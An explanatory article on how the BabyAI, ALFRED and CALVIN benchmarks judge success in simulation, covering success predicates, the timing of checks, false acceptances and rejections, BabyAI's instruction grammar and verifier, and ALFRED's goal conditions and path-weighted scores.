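# How instruction-following benchmarks check success in simulation: BabyAI, ALFRED and CALVIN

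## What does it mean for a simulator to check that an instruction was followed?

An instruction-following benchmark is a standard test for artificial agents that act on requests given in words. The agent receives a sentence such as "put the cup on the table" and acts for a while in a simulated world. A short program then reads the simulator's record of where things are and reports success or failure, without a person watching. The agent's score is the share of successes over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

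BabyAI, ALFRED and CALVIN are benchmarks of this kind. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-dimensional grid of rooms, where an agent follows instructions in a small artificial subset of English to find, move and unlock colored objects. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses simulated kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms, where an agent does chores that paid annotators described in their own words. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2021) uses a robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two lights and three blocks. The arm receives up to five instructions in a row.

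### A cup, a table and a line of code

For example, a simulated kitchen might contain a robot arm, a table, and a cup on the floor, and the instruction might be "put the cup on the table". The policy is the program that chooses the arm's actions, usually a trained neural network. At each step it receives a camera image and the instruction, and outputs a small movement of the arm. An episode is one attempt at the instruction, from the starting arrangement until the robot succeeds, stops or runs out of time. Its trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions.

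A simulator keeps an exact record of the world it renders in camera images. Everything it records at one moment is the simulator state. For example, the state might include the height of a cup's center (79 centimeters above the floor), the height of the tabletop (75 centimeters), that the cup and the tabletop are in contact, and that the gripper is open. The policy normally sees much less. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of programs that control robots and other equipment, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a check on simulator state may use quantities the robot cannot observe.

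The benchmark's designer now writes the line that decides the matter:

```
success = touching(cup, table) and center_height(cup) > top_height(table)
```

This is a success predicate, a true-or-false test on simulator state that determines whether the instruction counts as carried out. The test does not include the English sentence. Someone read the sentence, decided what it required of the cup and the table, and wrote two conditions. The second condition rules out a cup stuck to the underside of the table, which would also be touching it.

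### Why benchmarks use code for the verdict

The main reason is that people can't judge episodes as fast as training uses them. BabyAI's grid world runs at over 3,000 frames a second on a laptop. On a level where the agent has to put one object next to another in a single room, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues found that an agent learning by trial and error needed between 2.2 and 2.7 million episodes to reach a 99% success rate. A person who took ten seconds to judge each episode would need more than 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work, and they ran the experiment ten times.

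The trial-and-error method is reinforcement learning. The policy acts and receives a number called the reward, and training then adjusts the policy to make behavior that earned high rewards more likely. This doesn't require demonstrations of the right actions, but something has to supply the reward after every episode.

A success predicate can also serve as a reward for training. BabyAI gives a reward of 0 for failure and 1 − 0.9 × n/N for success, where n is the number of steps the agent took and N is the number allowed. An agent that finishes in a quarter of the allowed steps receives 0.775, and one that finishes on the last step receives 0.1. Mees and colleagues note that CALVIN's success check can likewise serve as a "sparse reward", meaning one that arrives only when a task is complete. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot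 behavior, describes a system called SimpleVLA-RL whose only reward is the simulator's success check. Starting from a single demonstration per task, its policy reached near-perfect scores. A mistake in the predicate would affect both what such a policy learns and how it is scored.

The check also gives the same result for the same state every time, so two laboratories can compare policies without first agreeing on a judge. CALVIN's long test has 1,000 chains of five instructions, and the policy gets the next instruction only after passing the check on the current one, so a single evaluation can require up to 5,000 immediate results. Quick, automatic checks also help to make training data. Wan and colleagues describe MimicGen, a program that adapts a few human demonstrations to new object positions, runs thousands of trials, and keeps the ones that pass the check.

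These checks depend on having the exact state of the world. A physics engine has the cup's exact position because it computes that position itself. A real robot has to estimate it from camera images, which is why Wan and colleagues treat such predicates as confined to simulation.

### Final state, two states, or an event

The line of code above does not specify which moment of the episode it applies to. Designers have made different choices, and these change what the instruction means in effect.

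A final-state check tests only the last state of the episode. In the cup example, it returns success if the cup is on the table at the end. ALFRED uses this kind of check. Once the agent stops, the program tests whether the right objects are in the right places and conditions.

A two-state check compares the first and last states of a stretch of behavior and ignores the states between them. For the cup, it could require that the cup was off the table at the start and on it at the end. CALVIN checks its tasks this way. Wan and colleagues classify CALVIN as a test that uses only the final state, but Mees and colleagues define completion as a change between the initial and final steps. If the wanted state holds at both the start and the end, a final-state check passes but a check that requires a change fails.

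An event check passes when a particular action or change happens during the episode. For the cup, it could require a step at which the gripper releases the cup and leaves it on the table. BabyAI has checks of this kind. *Unlock Pickup*, in Farama's current manual for the BabyAI environments, describes a task in which the episode ends when the agent picks up the correct box.

A final-state check computes *P*(last state), and a two-state check computes *P*(first state, last state). An event check is true if *P*(state before, action, state after) holds for at least one step. All three agree when the robot takes the cup from the floor and sets it on the table, but they disagree in many other cases.

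| What happens in the episode | Final-state check | Two-state check | Event check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup starts on the floor, and the robot sets it on the table | success | success | success |
| The cup starts on the table, and the robot does nothing | success | failure | failure |
| The cup starts on the table, and the robot lifts it and puts it back | success | failure | success |
| The robot sets the cup on the table, then knocks it to the floor | failure | failure | success |
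| The robot bumps a shelf, and the cup falls from it and lands on the table | success | success | failure |

No single column is clearly correct. The two-state check fails a robot that leaves a well-placed cup alone, even though someone who wants the table laid for breakfast would be satisfied. The event check passes a robot that at one point did what the instruction describes but left the cup in pieces on the floor. A designer can avoid some of these conflicts by choosing the starting arrangement. If the cup never starts on the table, the cases in two of the five rows cannot occur.

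The rule for ending an episode matters nearly as much as the predicate. In ALFRED, an episode ends when the policy issues a stop action, after 1,000 steps, or after more than ten failed actions. The predicate is checked on the last state, which is usually the one where the policy issued the stop action. Many robot benchmarks instead check the predicate throughout the episode and end it at the first state that passes, so a policy can succeed even if it would not have stopped there.

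*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark. The instruction is to put an object, here a computer mouse, on a stand. The predicate requires the mouse to be within 3 centimeters of the stand horizontally and the robot's two grippers to have received the command to open. It doesn't check height or contact. In the paper's test, the robot held the mouse above the stand, the grippers received the open command, and the predicate returned true on the next physics step. The episode ended there as a success, with the mouse still in the gripper 21 centimeters up. The mouse might have dropped onto the stand a moment later, but the episode ended too early to show whether it would.

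### When the verdict and the speaker disagree

Calling that verdict a mistake requires a standard outside the code, and the natural one is what a person who gave the instruction would accept. The standard has to allow for more than one reading, because people can understand the same sentence differently. A reading is one way a competent speaker could understand an instruction in its setting. If the kitchen has a dining table and a side table, "the table" may have two reasonable readings, and a robot that chooses either has followed the instruction.

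A false rejection is a verdict of failure on behavior that satisfies a reasonable reading of the instruction. A false acceptance is a verdict of success on behavior that satisfies no reasonable reading. With the predicate for the cup applied to the last state of the episode, the four possible outcomes look like this:

| | A competent speaker could say "yes, that is what I asked for" | No competent speaker would say so |
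|---|---|---|
| **The predicate returns success** | Correct acceptance: the cup stands on the bare tabletop | False acceptance: the gripper is still clamped on the cup, pressing it against the tabletop |
| **The predicate returns failure** | False rejection: the cup stands on a saucer on the table, so it touches the saucer and not the table | Correct rejection: the cup is still on the floor |

Under these definitions, behavior that fits an unusual but reasonable reading counts as following the instruction, even if most speakers would have meant something else. A false acceptance is therefore a fairly serious fault in a benchmark. Song and colleagues call the same two errors phantom success and silent failure, and leave the decision to a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene.

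Both kinds of error are common enough to matter. Across 142 tasks in three recent robot benchmarks, Song and colleagues found 61 distinct defects, 40 of them false acceptances and 21 false rejections. *Faster and Better?* (2026), an audit of seven benchmarks, found 22 bugs, including instructions that did not match their checks. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed episodes from OpenRUA, a robot-programming system. About a quarter of those failures involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or a predicate that contradicted it. Wan and colleagues observe that papers report a policy's success rate far more often than the error rate of the check behind it.

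Sorting an episode into the left or right column of the table requires a judgment about the speaker that the code does not contain. In the tools that designers use, the wording of an instruction can be only loosely connected to the success test. In PAIR's *Building task suites*, the manual for a university robotics toolkit, a designer types "put the apple on the plate" into one field, then enters the apple as the object to pick up and the plate as its destination in two others. Changing the sentence to "put the apple beside the plate" would leave those two fields unchanged. Isaac Lab Arena's *Task*, from the documentation of another simulation toolkit, lists four things that a task specifies, none of which is the wording of an instruction: a success condition, a failure condition, a way to reset the scene, and what to measure.

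BabyAI links its instructions and its test more closely. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues use an artificial language with a defined meaning both to instruct the agent and to verify what it did, though they still chose that meaning themselves.

Finding the errors therefore requires a second interpretation of the instruction, made without looking at the code. Song and colleagues had a language model describe each task twice, once from the instruction alone and once from the checker's code alone, and then build situations in the simulator where the two descriptions should imply different verdicts. In 183 of these situations, the checker returned the verdict the model had predicted. A separate model, which was given the instruction, the pictures and the verdicts but not the code, then rejected about two thirds of the 183. One permitted reason for rejection was that the state the checker had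 accepted was a reasonable success.

Whether an instruction was followed can depend on things the simulator does not record. Suppose the instruction is to put a cup on the table, and the predicate checks that the cup touches the table and that its center is higher than the tabletop. A cup lying on its side passes. A parent clearing toys off the floor would accept this, but someone about to pour tea would not. If the positions and contacts are the same in both cases, no predicate on the simulator state can return the right answer for both speakers.

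## How does BabyAI verify an instruction?

BabyAI calls the program that judges an episode the verifier. It can read the whole situation from a short record: the agent's square and direction, the object it carries, what is on every other square, and whether each door is open. Every object fills exactly one square of a grid and has no orientation, so BabyAI has no cases like a cup lying on its side, which would complicate a check for "put the cup on the table".

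### The grid and the agent

The grid is divided into rooms by walls with doors in them. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) divides the platform's nineteen levels into small ones, with a single room, and big ones, which usually have three rows of three rooms. The rooms contain balls, boxes and keys in six colors: red, green, blue, purple, yellow and grey. Doors come in the same colors and are open, closed or locked. To unlock a door, the agent must carry a key of the same color.

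The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move one square forward, pick up an object, drop the object it is carrying, toggle a door, and signal that it is done. The *API Reference* for a variant of Minigrid, the software library BabyAI is built on, specifies that picking up, dropping and toggling act on the square directly in front of the agent. The agent can carry only one object at a time.

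At each step, the agent receives the instruction, its compass direction and a view of the seven-by-seven block of squares ahead of it. In the original version, the view is a table of numbers instead of a picture. Hui and colleagues explain that each square has three numbers, which give the type of object, its color, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. Walls block the agent's view. The verifier works from the full grid, so it can match a description to a ball three rooms away that the agent has never seen.

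### The grammar

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call the language of BabyAI's instructions Baby Language. They meant it to be easy for people to understand, and its rules fit on a few lines. Square brackets mark parts that the sentence may leave out:

```
instruction → part
            | part ", then" part
            | part "after you" part
part        → clause
            | clause "and" clause
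clause      → "go to" (portable or door)
            | "pick up" portable
            | "open" door
            | "put" portable "next to" (portable or door)
portable    → article [color] ("ball" or "box" or "key") [location]
door        → article [color] "door" [location]
article     → "a" | "the"
color       → "red" | "green" | "blue" | "purple" | "yellow" | "grey"
location    → "on your left" | "on your right"
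            | "in front of you" | "behind you"
```

A program produces a sentence by starting at "instruction" and repeatedly choosing one of the options on the right until only words remain. For example, it might choose two parts joined by ", then", make each part a single clause, and produce "go to the red ball, then pick up the key on your left".

An instruction contains at most one "then" or "after you", with up to two clauses joined by "and" on each side. The longest instructions therefore have four clauses, and the grammar yields more than 10^19 instructions. It separates portable objects from doors to rule out instructions such as "pick up the door", which no agent could carry out.

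The connector between two clauses determines whether the agent must complete them in a particular order. With "then", the agent must complete the left clause first. With "after you", it must complete the right clause first, so "open the red door after you pick up the key" requires picking up the key before opening the door. With "and", the agent must complete both clauses, in either order.

Most levels use only part of the language. According to the Farama Foundation's *Boss Level* page, the command in the hardest level can be any sentence the grammar allows. In the level described on the foundation's *Pickup Dist* page, an instruction can name an object by its color alone.

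Instructions don't say how to do the task. To follow "go to the blue box", an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and move a ball out of the way. The verifier doesn't check for these steps either. In one level, GoToImpUnlock, the target may be in a locked room, and the agent has to work out that it needs the key. An improved agent that Hui and colleagues trained on a million demonstrations succeeded there in 84.0% of trials, its lowest score on any of the nineteen levels.

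### One structure for the sentence and the check

A system that takes instructions from people has to convert their words into something a program can test, and this step can go wrong. A parser might attach "on your left" to the wrong noun. BabyAI has no parser on the verifier's side. It generates the instruction as a data structure first, then derives both the English sentence and the test from it. For "go to the red ball, then pick up the key on your left", the structure is:

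```
first:   action = go to     type = ball   color = red   location = any
second:  action = pick up   type = key    color = any   location = left
```

BabyAI stores each instruction as a set of fields, which one piece of code turns into a sentence for the agent. The verifier reads the fields directly and never parses the sentence, so a parsing error can't cause a wrong verdict. Every new sentence also comes with its own test, so nobody has to annotate thousands of sentences with their success conditions.

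Whether an instruction's words agree with its success check depends on the two pieces of code that use the instruction's structure. When the location field contains "left", one writes "on your left" and the other applies a geometric rule. That rule could have been different without changing the words.

### Versions of the verifier

Since 2018, BabyAI has moved from Mila, the Montreal institute where it began, to the Farama Foundation. In the 2020 release, BabyAI 1.1, Hui and colleagues made two changes to the standard agent's neural network and one to how it encodes the view. According to Mila's *BabyAI 1.1* page, all the BabyAI environments have been part of the Minigrid library, which the Farama Foundation maintains, since 2023, and the original code is no longer actively maintained. Minigrid 3.1.0, released in May 2026, is a maintenance release that adds support for newer versions of Python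 (Farama Foundation, *Release Notes*, 2026).

Unless the text names another version, the rules below for matching objects, testing clauses and enforcing order come from an early version of the verifier, which is short enough to explain in full. Its language differs slightly from the published grammar. It has a clause for dropping an object but none for putting one object next to another, and it can describe a door as locked. Minigrid's verifier has to handle the published language, so its code differs.

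### Which objects fit the description

BabyAI first lists the objects that match a description in the instruction. The early verifier searches every square of the grid and checks each object's type, color, location, and whether it is locked. It ignores any of these properties that the instruction doesn't specify, so "a ball" matches balls of every color.

None of the four tests depends on whether the instruction says "a" or "the". "A red ball" and "the red ball" produce the same list of objects, and any object on the list satisfies the instruction. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues state this rule for "a", giving the example that an agent told to go to a red door succeeds at any red door. An English speaker expects "the" to refer to exactly one candidate. The check doesn't enforce this, which does no harm as long as the program that writes the instructions uses "the" only when a single object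 matches the description.

How many objects fit a description depends on how the rooms are filled. In the early version, the routine that adds extra objects to a level skips any combination of type and color already present. If the level has a red ball, the routine won't add a second, so "the red ball" stays unique, though "the ball" may still fit several objects. The *API Reference* lists this behavior as a setting that is on by default. With the setting off, two red balls can appear, and the agent can satisfy "go to a red ball" by going to either one.

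Location takes a little geometry. Let **v** be the step from the agent's starting square to the object, counted in columns to the right and rows down. Let **f** be the direction the agent faces, as a step of one square, and let **r** be the step of one square to its right. If **f** = (f₁, f₂), then **r** = (−f₂, f₁). The verifier multiplies the matching numbers of two steps and adds the results, an operation called the dot product, and looks at the sign:

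| Words in the instruction | Condition |
|---|---|
| "in front of you" | **f** · **v** > 0 |
| "behind you" | **f** · **v** < 0 |
| "on your right" | **r** · **v** > 0 |
| "on your left" | **r** · **v** < 0 |

Suppose the agent starts in column 3, row 3, facing right, so that **f** = (1, 0) and **r** = (0, 1). A key in column 5, row 1 lies at **v** = (2, −2). Then **v** · **f** = 2 and **v** · **r** = −2, so the key is in front of the agent and on its left. Each phrase covers half of the grid, so an object can match two of them. An object straight ahead is neither left nor right, however far away it is. Walls make no difference, so a key two rooms away can be "on your left".

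BabyAI interprets phrases such as "in front of you" and "behind you" relative to where the agent started. If the agent walks past a ball that was in front of it, the ball still counts as "in front of you". An agent that reads "behind you" must therefore remember its starting position throughout the search.

### What makes each clause true

After every action, the verifier tests the current clause against the new state. Each verb has its own condition.

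BabyAI counts a "go to" instruction as complete when a matching object is in the square directly in front of the agent, so the agent must face the object as well as be next to it. The route doesn't matter, and a single turn on the spot is enough if the object is already in an adjacent square. The early version has one exception for goal squares, which are floor tiles that the agent must stand on.

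A "pick up" instruction is satisfied when the agent is carrying a matching object and was carrying nothing one step earlier. The check therefore passes only on the step when the agent picks up the object.

An "open" clause is true when the agent faces a matching door and the door is open, regardless of who opened it or when. This hardly matters for a one-clause instruction, because doors start closed and only the agent can open them. The agent is facing the door when it opens it, so the episode ends in success at that moment.

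When an instruction has two clauses, the agent can pass the second without repeating an action it took before completing the first. Suppose the instruction is "go to the blue ball, then open the red door", and the ball is in the next room. The agent opens the red door to get there and reaches the ball. If it then turns around to face the door, which is still open, the second clause passes without another toggle.

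A "drop" clause is true when the agent was carrying a particular object one step earlier and now carries nothing. The verifier takes the object from the preceding "pick up" clause, since the "drop" clause doesn't describe it.

In the published language, a "put next to" instruction describes two objects. The agent must pick up an object that fits the first description and drop it in a square beside an object that fits the second. The Farama Foundation's *Put Next* page describes the task as moving A next to B and C next to D, although its template allows only one such move. The page notes that the level has a very large number of possible instructions. Six colors and three types for each object already give 18 × 18 = 324 combinations of words.

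The verifier runs after each action and stops checking a clause the first time the clause is satisfied. Once the agent has completed a "go to the ball" clause, it can walk away from the ball and the clause still counts as completed.

The agent's starting position prevents some accidental successes. The early version places the agent at random in a room and repeats the placement until the square in front of the agent is empty or a wall. Otherwise, the agent could start an episode facing the red ball, and almost any first action that kept it facing the ball would satisfy "go to the red ball".

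### How the verifier enforces order

For an instruction with several clauses, the early version keeps a list of the clauses and tests them one at a time. When a clause passes, the verifier starts testing the next one after the following action, so one action can complete only one clause. The instruction succeeds when the last clause passes.

An ordered list of clauses works for "then", and for "after you" if the list reverses the two clauses. It can't express "and", which allows either order, because a list always imposes one. For "and", a verifier has to test both clauses at once and record which has passed.

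If the agent does the second task before the first, the early version doesn't count it as a failure. It isn't testing that clause yet, so the agent gets no credit and must repeat the task after finishing the first, which is sometimes impossible. For example, suppose the instruction is "go to the red ball, then pick up a key", the room has one key, and the agent picks it up on its way to the ball. When the second clause begins, the verifier lists the keys on the grid. The only key is no longer on the grid because the agent is carrying it, so the list is empty. Dropping the key and picking it up again doesn't help, because the verifier makes the list only once.

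Longer instructions are also harder for trained agents. The agent that Hui and colleagues trained on a million demonstrations succeeded in at least 99.6% of trials on every level with one-clause instructions, except the level with the unmentioned locked rooms. Its success rate was 96.7% on GoToSeq, where every clause is a "go to", 93.9% on SynthSeq, which mixes the verbs, and 90.4% on the Boss Level, where the 2018 agent had reached 77%. These figures come from one training run per level, with 512 test trials each.

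### One instruction from start to verdict

Suppose an agent in a single room is told to "go to the red ball, then pick up the key on your left". The agent starts in column 3, row 3, facing right. The red ball is in column 6, row 3, a blue key is in column 5, row 1, and a green key is in column 5, row 5. Rows count downward, so the blue key is toward the top of the room. The early verifier begins with the first clause and finds one match, the red ball.

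| Step | Action | Agent (column, row) and direction | Square in front | Clause under test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (3, 3), right | empty | go to | not yet tested |
| 1 | forward | (4, 3), right | empty | go to | false |
| 2 | forward | (5, 3), right | red ball | go to | true |
| 3 | turn left | (5, 3), up | empty | pick up | false |
| 4 | forward | (5, 2), up | blue key | pick up | false |
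| 5 | pick up | (5, 2), up | empty | pick up | true: success |

At step 2 the first clause passes, and the verifier searches for keys on the left. Measured from the starting square, the blue key is at (2, −2) and the green key is at (2, 2). The agent faces right, so **r** = (0, 1). The keys' dot products with **r** are −2 and 2, so only the blue key is on the left. At step 4 the agent faces this key but isn't carrying it. At step 5 it is carrying the key and was carrying nothing at step 4, so the second clause passes. The list is now empty and the episode ends.

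The result changes if the agent takes a different route to the ball. Suppose it first moves down to row 4, walks to column 6 and then turns to face the ball from below. The first clause passes after seven steps, with the agent facing up. The early verifier then prepares the second clause. It still measures from the starting square, but it uses the agent's current direction. This flaw was probably a slip, since the variable's name refers to the starting direction.

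With the agent facing up, **r** = (1, 0), and "on your left" means any column to the left of column 3. Both keys are in column 5, so the list of matching keys is empty and the agent can't complete the instruction. Someone who gave the instruction at the start, when the blue key was on the agent's left, wouldn't expect the route to matter. The sentence and the test still come from the same structure, but the code applies a faulty rule to one of its fields.

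### The reward and the end of the episode

BabyAI gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × n/N for a success after n of N allowed steps. If the limit were 100 steps, the agent in the table would receive 1 − 0.9 × 5/100 = 0.955, and each further step would have lowered its reward by 0.009. The formula is the same in Hui and colleagues' report and in Minigrid's current manual. It gives no partial credit, so an agent that completes three clauses out of four receives 0.

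Training adds a second incentive for speed. Hui and colleagues discounted future rewards by 1% per step, which is common in reinforcement learning. Demonstrations on the Boss Level averaged 84 steps, and at the start of an episode, a reward 84 steps away counts for about 43% of its full value.

Average reward and success rate can rank two agents differently. An agent that always succeeds, but only on the last allowed step, gets an average reward of 0.1. An agent that succeeds in one episode out of five, using a tenth of the allowed steps when it does, gets 0.91 for each success and 0.18 on average. BabyAI's published scores are success rates, so the first agent would score 100% and the second 20%.

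An agent in BabyAI doesn't have to say when it has finished. The current manual lists the "done" action as unused on its BabyAI pages, and the level on the Farama Foundation's *Pickup* page ends as soon as the agent picks up the object. Some Minigrid tasks outside BabyAI have stricter rules. In the one on the Farama Foundation's *Go To Object* page, the agent earns its reward only if it performs "done" next to the correct object. Merely passing the object earns nothing there, whereas in BabyAI facing it for one step is enough.

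BabyAI also penalizes mistakes less than a similar Minigrid task outside BabyAI does. In the BabyAI levels where the agent puts one object next to another, the Farama Foundation says an episode ends when the agent finishes the task or time runs out. In the other Minigrid task, it says the episode also ends if the agent picks up the wrong object. In BabyAI, the agent can put the wrong object down and try another, losing only the reward for the steps it used.

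## How does ALFRED decide that a household task is done?

ALFRED, like BabyAI, takes its test for success from a data structure. BabyAI also generates the instruction from that structure, but in ALFRED people write the instructions last, after watching a video of the task, and their wording has no effect on the test.

### From parameters to sentences

Shridhar and colleagues began each item with a task type and a set of parameters. The parameters are the kind of object to move, the kind of place where it should end up, in some tasks a container to put it in first, and one of 120 simulated rooms. Anything that can hold an object, such as a drawer, a sink or a table, is a receptacle. There are seven task types:

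| Task type | What has to be true at the end |
|---|---|
| Pick & Place | An object of the right kind is in or on a receptacle of the right kind |
| Pick Two & Place | Two objects of the same kind are there |
| Stack & Place | The object is in a movable container, such as a mug, and the container is in or on the receptacle |
| Clean & Place | A cleaned object is in or on the receptacle |
| Heat & Place | A heated object is in or on the receptacle |
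| Cool & Place | A cooled object is in or on the receptacle |
| Examine in Light | The agent is holding the object by a lamp that is on |

Each task's folder name lists its parameters. Several of these names appear in *alfred / models /eval /eval_task.py*, a modified copy of ALFRED's evaluation script. In "pick_and_place_with_movable_recep-Pen-Mug-Desk-309", the agent has to put a pen in a mug and the mug on a desk in room 309. In "pick_heat_then_place_in_recep-AppleSliced-None-GarbageCan-10", it has to heat a slice of apple and put it in the garbage can. Tasks only have to be possible in the simulator, so some, like this one, are things few people would want done.

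The next step was to state the goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. PDDL describes a world through statements that are true or false, such as "the agent is holding the knife". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the statements it makes true or false. A goal is a set of statements that must all be true at the end.

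*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on planning, includes a PDDL description of ALFRED's world with statements such as "isHot", "isClean" and "objectAtReceptacle". In that style, and with two extra statements for the kinds of object and receptacle, the goal of having a hot potato slice on a counter looks roughly like this:

```
(exists (?o - object ?r - receptacle)
  (and (potatoSlice ?o)
       (counterTop ?r)
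       (isHot ?o)
       (objectAtReceptacle ?o ?r)))
```

The goal condition is met when all four statements are true of some object *o* and some receptacle *r*. It doesn't specify a particular slice or counter, and it contains no English sentence.

A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, then produced a demonstration. The planner had the full state of the room and exact rules for the effects of each action, whereas an agent taking the test sees only images from its own camera. Shridhar and colleagues generated three demonstrations for each of 2,685 combinations of parameters, for a total of 8,055 demonstrations averaging 50 actions each.

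After the demonstrations were made, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, watched a video of each one and wrote instructions that would tell a "smart robot" how to do the same. A timeline under the video divided it into stages, such as walking to the knife or heating the slice. The workers wrote one instruction for each stage and one sentence for the overall goal, which together make up a directive. At least three workers described each demonstration, and ALFRED has 25,743 directives in all.

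One ALFRED directive has the goal "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker" and includes the instruction "Walk to the coffee maker on the right." The test for such a task checks only whether a cleaned mug is in a coffee machine. It would be the same if the worker who wrote the directive had written "wash" instead of "rinse off", or had mistaken the mug for a bowl. The test doesn't check whether the agent followed the step-by-step instructions, so an agent that takes another route to the coffee maker can still pass.

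### Four conditions for a hot potato slice

Shridhar and colleagues explain ALFRED's success check with a task in which the agent has to put a hot slice of potato on the counter. An attempt passes if at least one heated slice is on a counter top when the episode ends. A kitchen may have several counters, and slicing a potato produces several slices, so many different final states count as success.

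ALFRED also gives partial credit. It divides each task into goal conditions, which are the separate requirements that make up the task. This task has four:

1. A potato is sliced.
2. A potato slice is heated.
3. A potato slice is on a counter top.
4. The same slice is both heated and on a counter top.

Without the fourth condition, an agent could pass by heating one slice, leaving it in the microwave, and putting a cold slice on the counter.

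| What the agent has done by the end | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced a potato, heated a slice and put it on the counter | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4/4 | success |
| Sliced a potato and moved a slice to the counter without heating it | yes | no | yes | no | 2/4 | failure |
| Heated one slice, left it in the microwave and put another on the counter | yes | yes | yes | no | 3/4 | failure |

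The example in the second row comes from the paper, and it shows that an agent can meet half the conditions without doing much of the task. If the potato is already on a countertop and the agent slices it there, the slices are on a countertop too, so the agent meets two of the four conditions with a single cut.

The number of conditions varies with the task. Most Pick & Place tasks have only one, the final position of the object. The average across ALFRED is 2.55.

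### From conditions to scores

ALFRED's main score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent met every goal condition. The second score, goal-condition success, is the share of conditions met. Each also has a path-weighted version, which lowers the score of an agent that takes longer than the planner did:

*p* = *s* × *L*\* / max(*L*\*, *L*)

Here *s* is the unweighted score for the episode, *L*\* is the number of actions in the demonstration, and *L* is the number of actions the agent took. If the demonstration has 50 actions and the agent succeeds in 100, its score is 1 × 50/100 = 0.5. An agent that succeeds in 40 actions scores 1, because the formula gives no bonus for taking fewer actions than the demonstration. An agent can take fewer because the planner's route is efficient but not always the shortest.

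Researchers still use these scores. *Mastering PokeGym* (2026) reports both goal-condition success and its path-weighted version for an agent tested on ALFRED.

Goal-condition success can be averaged in two ways, which can give very different results. Shridhar and colleagues describe taking the mean of the episode scores. The copied evaluation script instead pools the episodes, dividing the total number of conditions met by the total number of conditions. Suppose an agent meets the only condition in one task and none of the four conditions in another. The mean of the two episode scores is 50%, but the pooled score is 1/5, or 20%. Pooling gives more weight to tasks with more conditions, which tend to be harder.

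The script also gives long tasks more weight when it averages the path-weighted scores. It multiplies each score by the length of the task's demonstration, adds the results, and divides by the total length of all the demonstrations. If an agent completes one task in 20 actions, the same number as in the demonstration, and fails another whose demonstration has 80 actions, its path-weighted success rate is 20/100, or 20%, although it completed half of the tasks.

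ALFRED limits an agent to 1,000 steps and ten failed actions. Demonstrations average 50 actions, so the step limit leaves ample time for exploring. A failed action is any that the simulator can't carry out, such as walking into a wall or trying to pick up a countertop, so the limit on failures is much tighter for an agent that often bumps into furniture.

An agent can still succeed after reaching a limit. The evaluation script, *alfred/models/eval/eval_task.py*, leaves its loop at either limit and then runs the same goal check as after a stop action. For example, an agent that puts the hot slice on the counter and then keeps bumping into walls until the episode ends still succeeds, as long as the slice stays where it is. The script also adds up the rewards from each step, but the total doesn't affect the success rate.

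For the official test, researchers run their agent and send the leaderboard a file of its actions rather than their own judgment of whether it succeeded, as Shridhar and colleagues explain in the instructions for ALFRED's code. Replaying those actions in the simulator reproduces the final state.

### What counts as heated, cooled, cleaned or examined

ALFRED runs on AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Positions are simple to test because AI2-THOR tracks what is in or on each receptacle. Heat and cleanliness are less straightforward, and the simulator has its own rules for both.

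According to Ai2's *Material Properties* page for the version of the simulator that ALFRED uses, every object is hot, cold or at room temperature. Objects in a running microwave or over a lit stove burner become hot, and objects in a fridge become cold. Once an object leaves the source of heat or cold, it gradually returns to room temperature. Some dishes, pans and cloths can also be dirty, and running water cleans them.

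These rules don't suit ALFRED's tasks very well. A slow agent could heat a potato slice properly, only for the slice to cool to room temperature before the agent reached the counter. ALFRED also has a task that requires a cleaned slice of lettuce in the fridge, but Ai2's page doesn't list lettuce as an object that can change between dirty and clean.

ALFRED adds a layer of code between the agent and the simulator, and this layer seems to keep its own lists of heated, cooled and cleaned objects. An object gets on a list when the agent performs a particular action:

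| List | The agent's action | Objects added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Heated | Turns on a microwave | Everything inside it |
| Cooled | Closes a fridge | Everything inside it |
| Cleaned | Turns on a faucet | Everything in the nearest sink basin |

To heat a slice, the agent opens the microwave, puts the slice inside, closes the door and turns the microwave on. The slice counts as heated as soon as the microwave turns on. The agent then has to turn the microwave off before opening the door, because AI2-THOR doesn't allow the agent to open a running microwave. The slice counts as cooled as soon as the fridge door closes on it. If the agent put a mug under a faucet that was already running, the mug would not count as cleaned until the agent turned the faucet off and on again.

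The lists seem only to grow during an episode, so an object stays on a list once it has been added. A slice that has been out of the microwave for 500 steps still counts as heated. If the agent heats a slice and then puts it in the fridge, the slice is on both the heated and cooled lists, and it would pass the check for a hot slice on the counter even though the simulator records it as cold.

ALFRED checks the final state, but part of that state is a record of past events. In a task that involves placing a heated slice, the slice must be in the right position at the end, so the agent can spoil the result by moving it again, whereas the heating only has to have happened at some point. *Learning to Reason over Scene Graphs* (2023), which trained a small language model to plan ALFRED tasks, describes the same combination for cleaning, where the task is complete only when the object in the right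 place is marked "clean".

Slicing shows most clearly that ALFRED's marks are separate from the simulator's own properties. In AI2-THOR, each slice gets a new identifier based on the original object's. According to Ai2's page, slicing a cooked potato produces cooked slices, but ALFRED's list of heated objects would contain the whole potato's identifier, not the slices'. If an agent microwaved the potato before slicing it, ALFRED would not count any of the slices as heated.

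Slicing a heated object does seem to produce slices that are not heated. Someone who modified a copy of the evaluation script used it to replay planned actions and left comments on tasks that went wrong. Three of the comments describe a heated apple whose slices were not heated, although one of those tasks involves a potato. The planner's demonstration for the potato task avoids the problem by slicing the potato before heating it.

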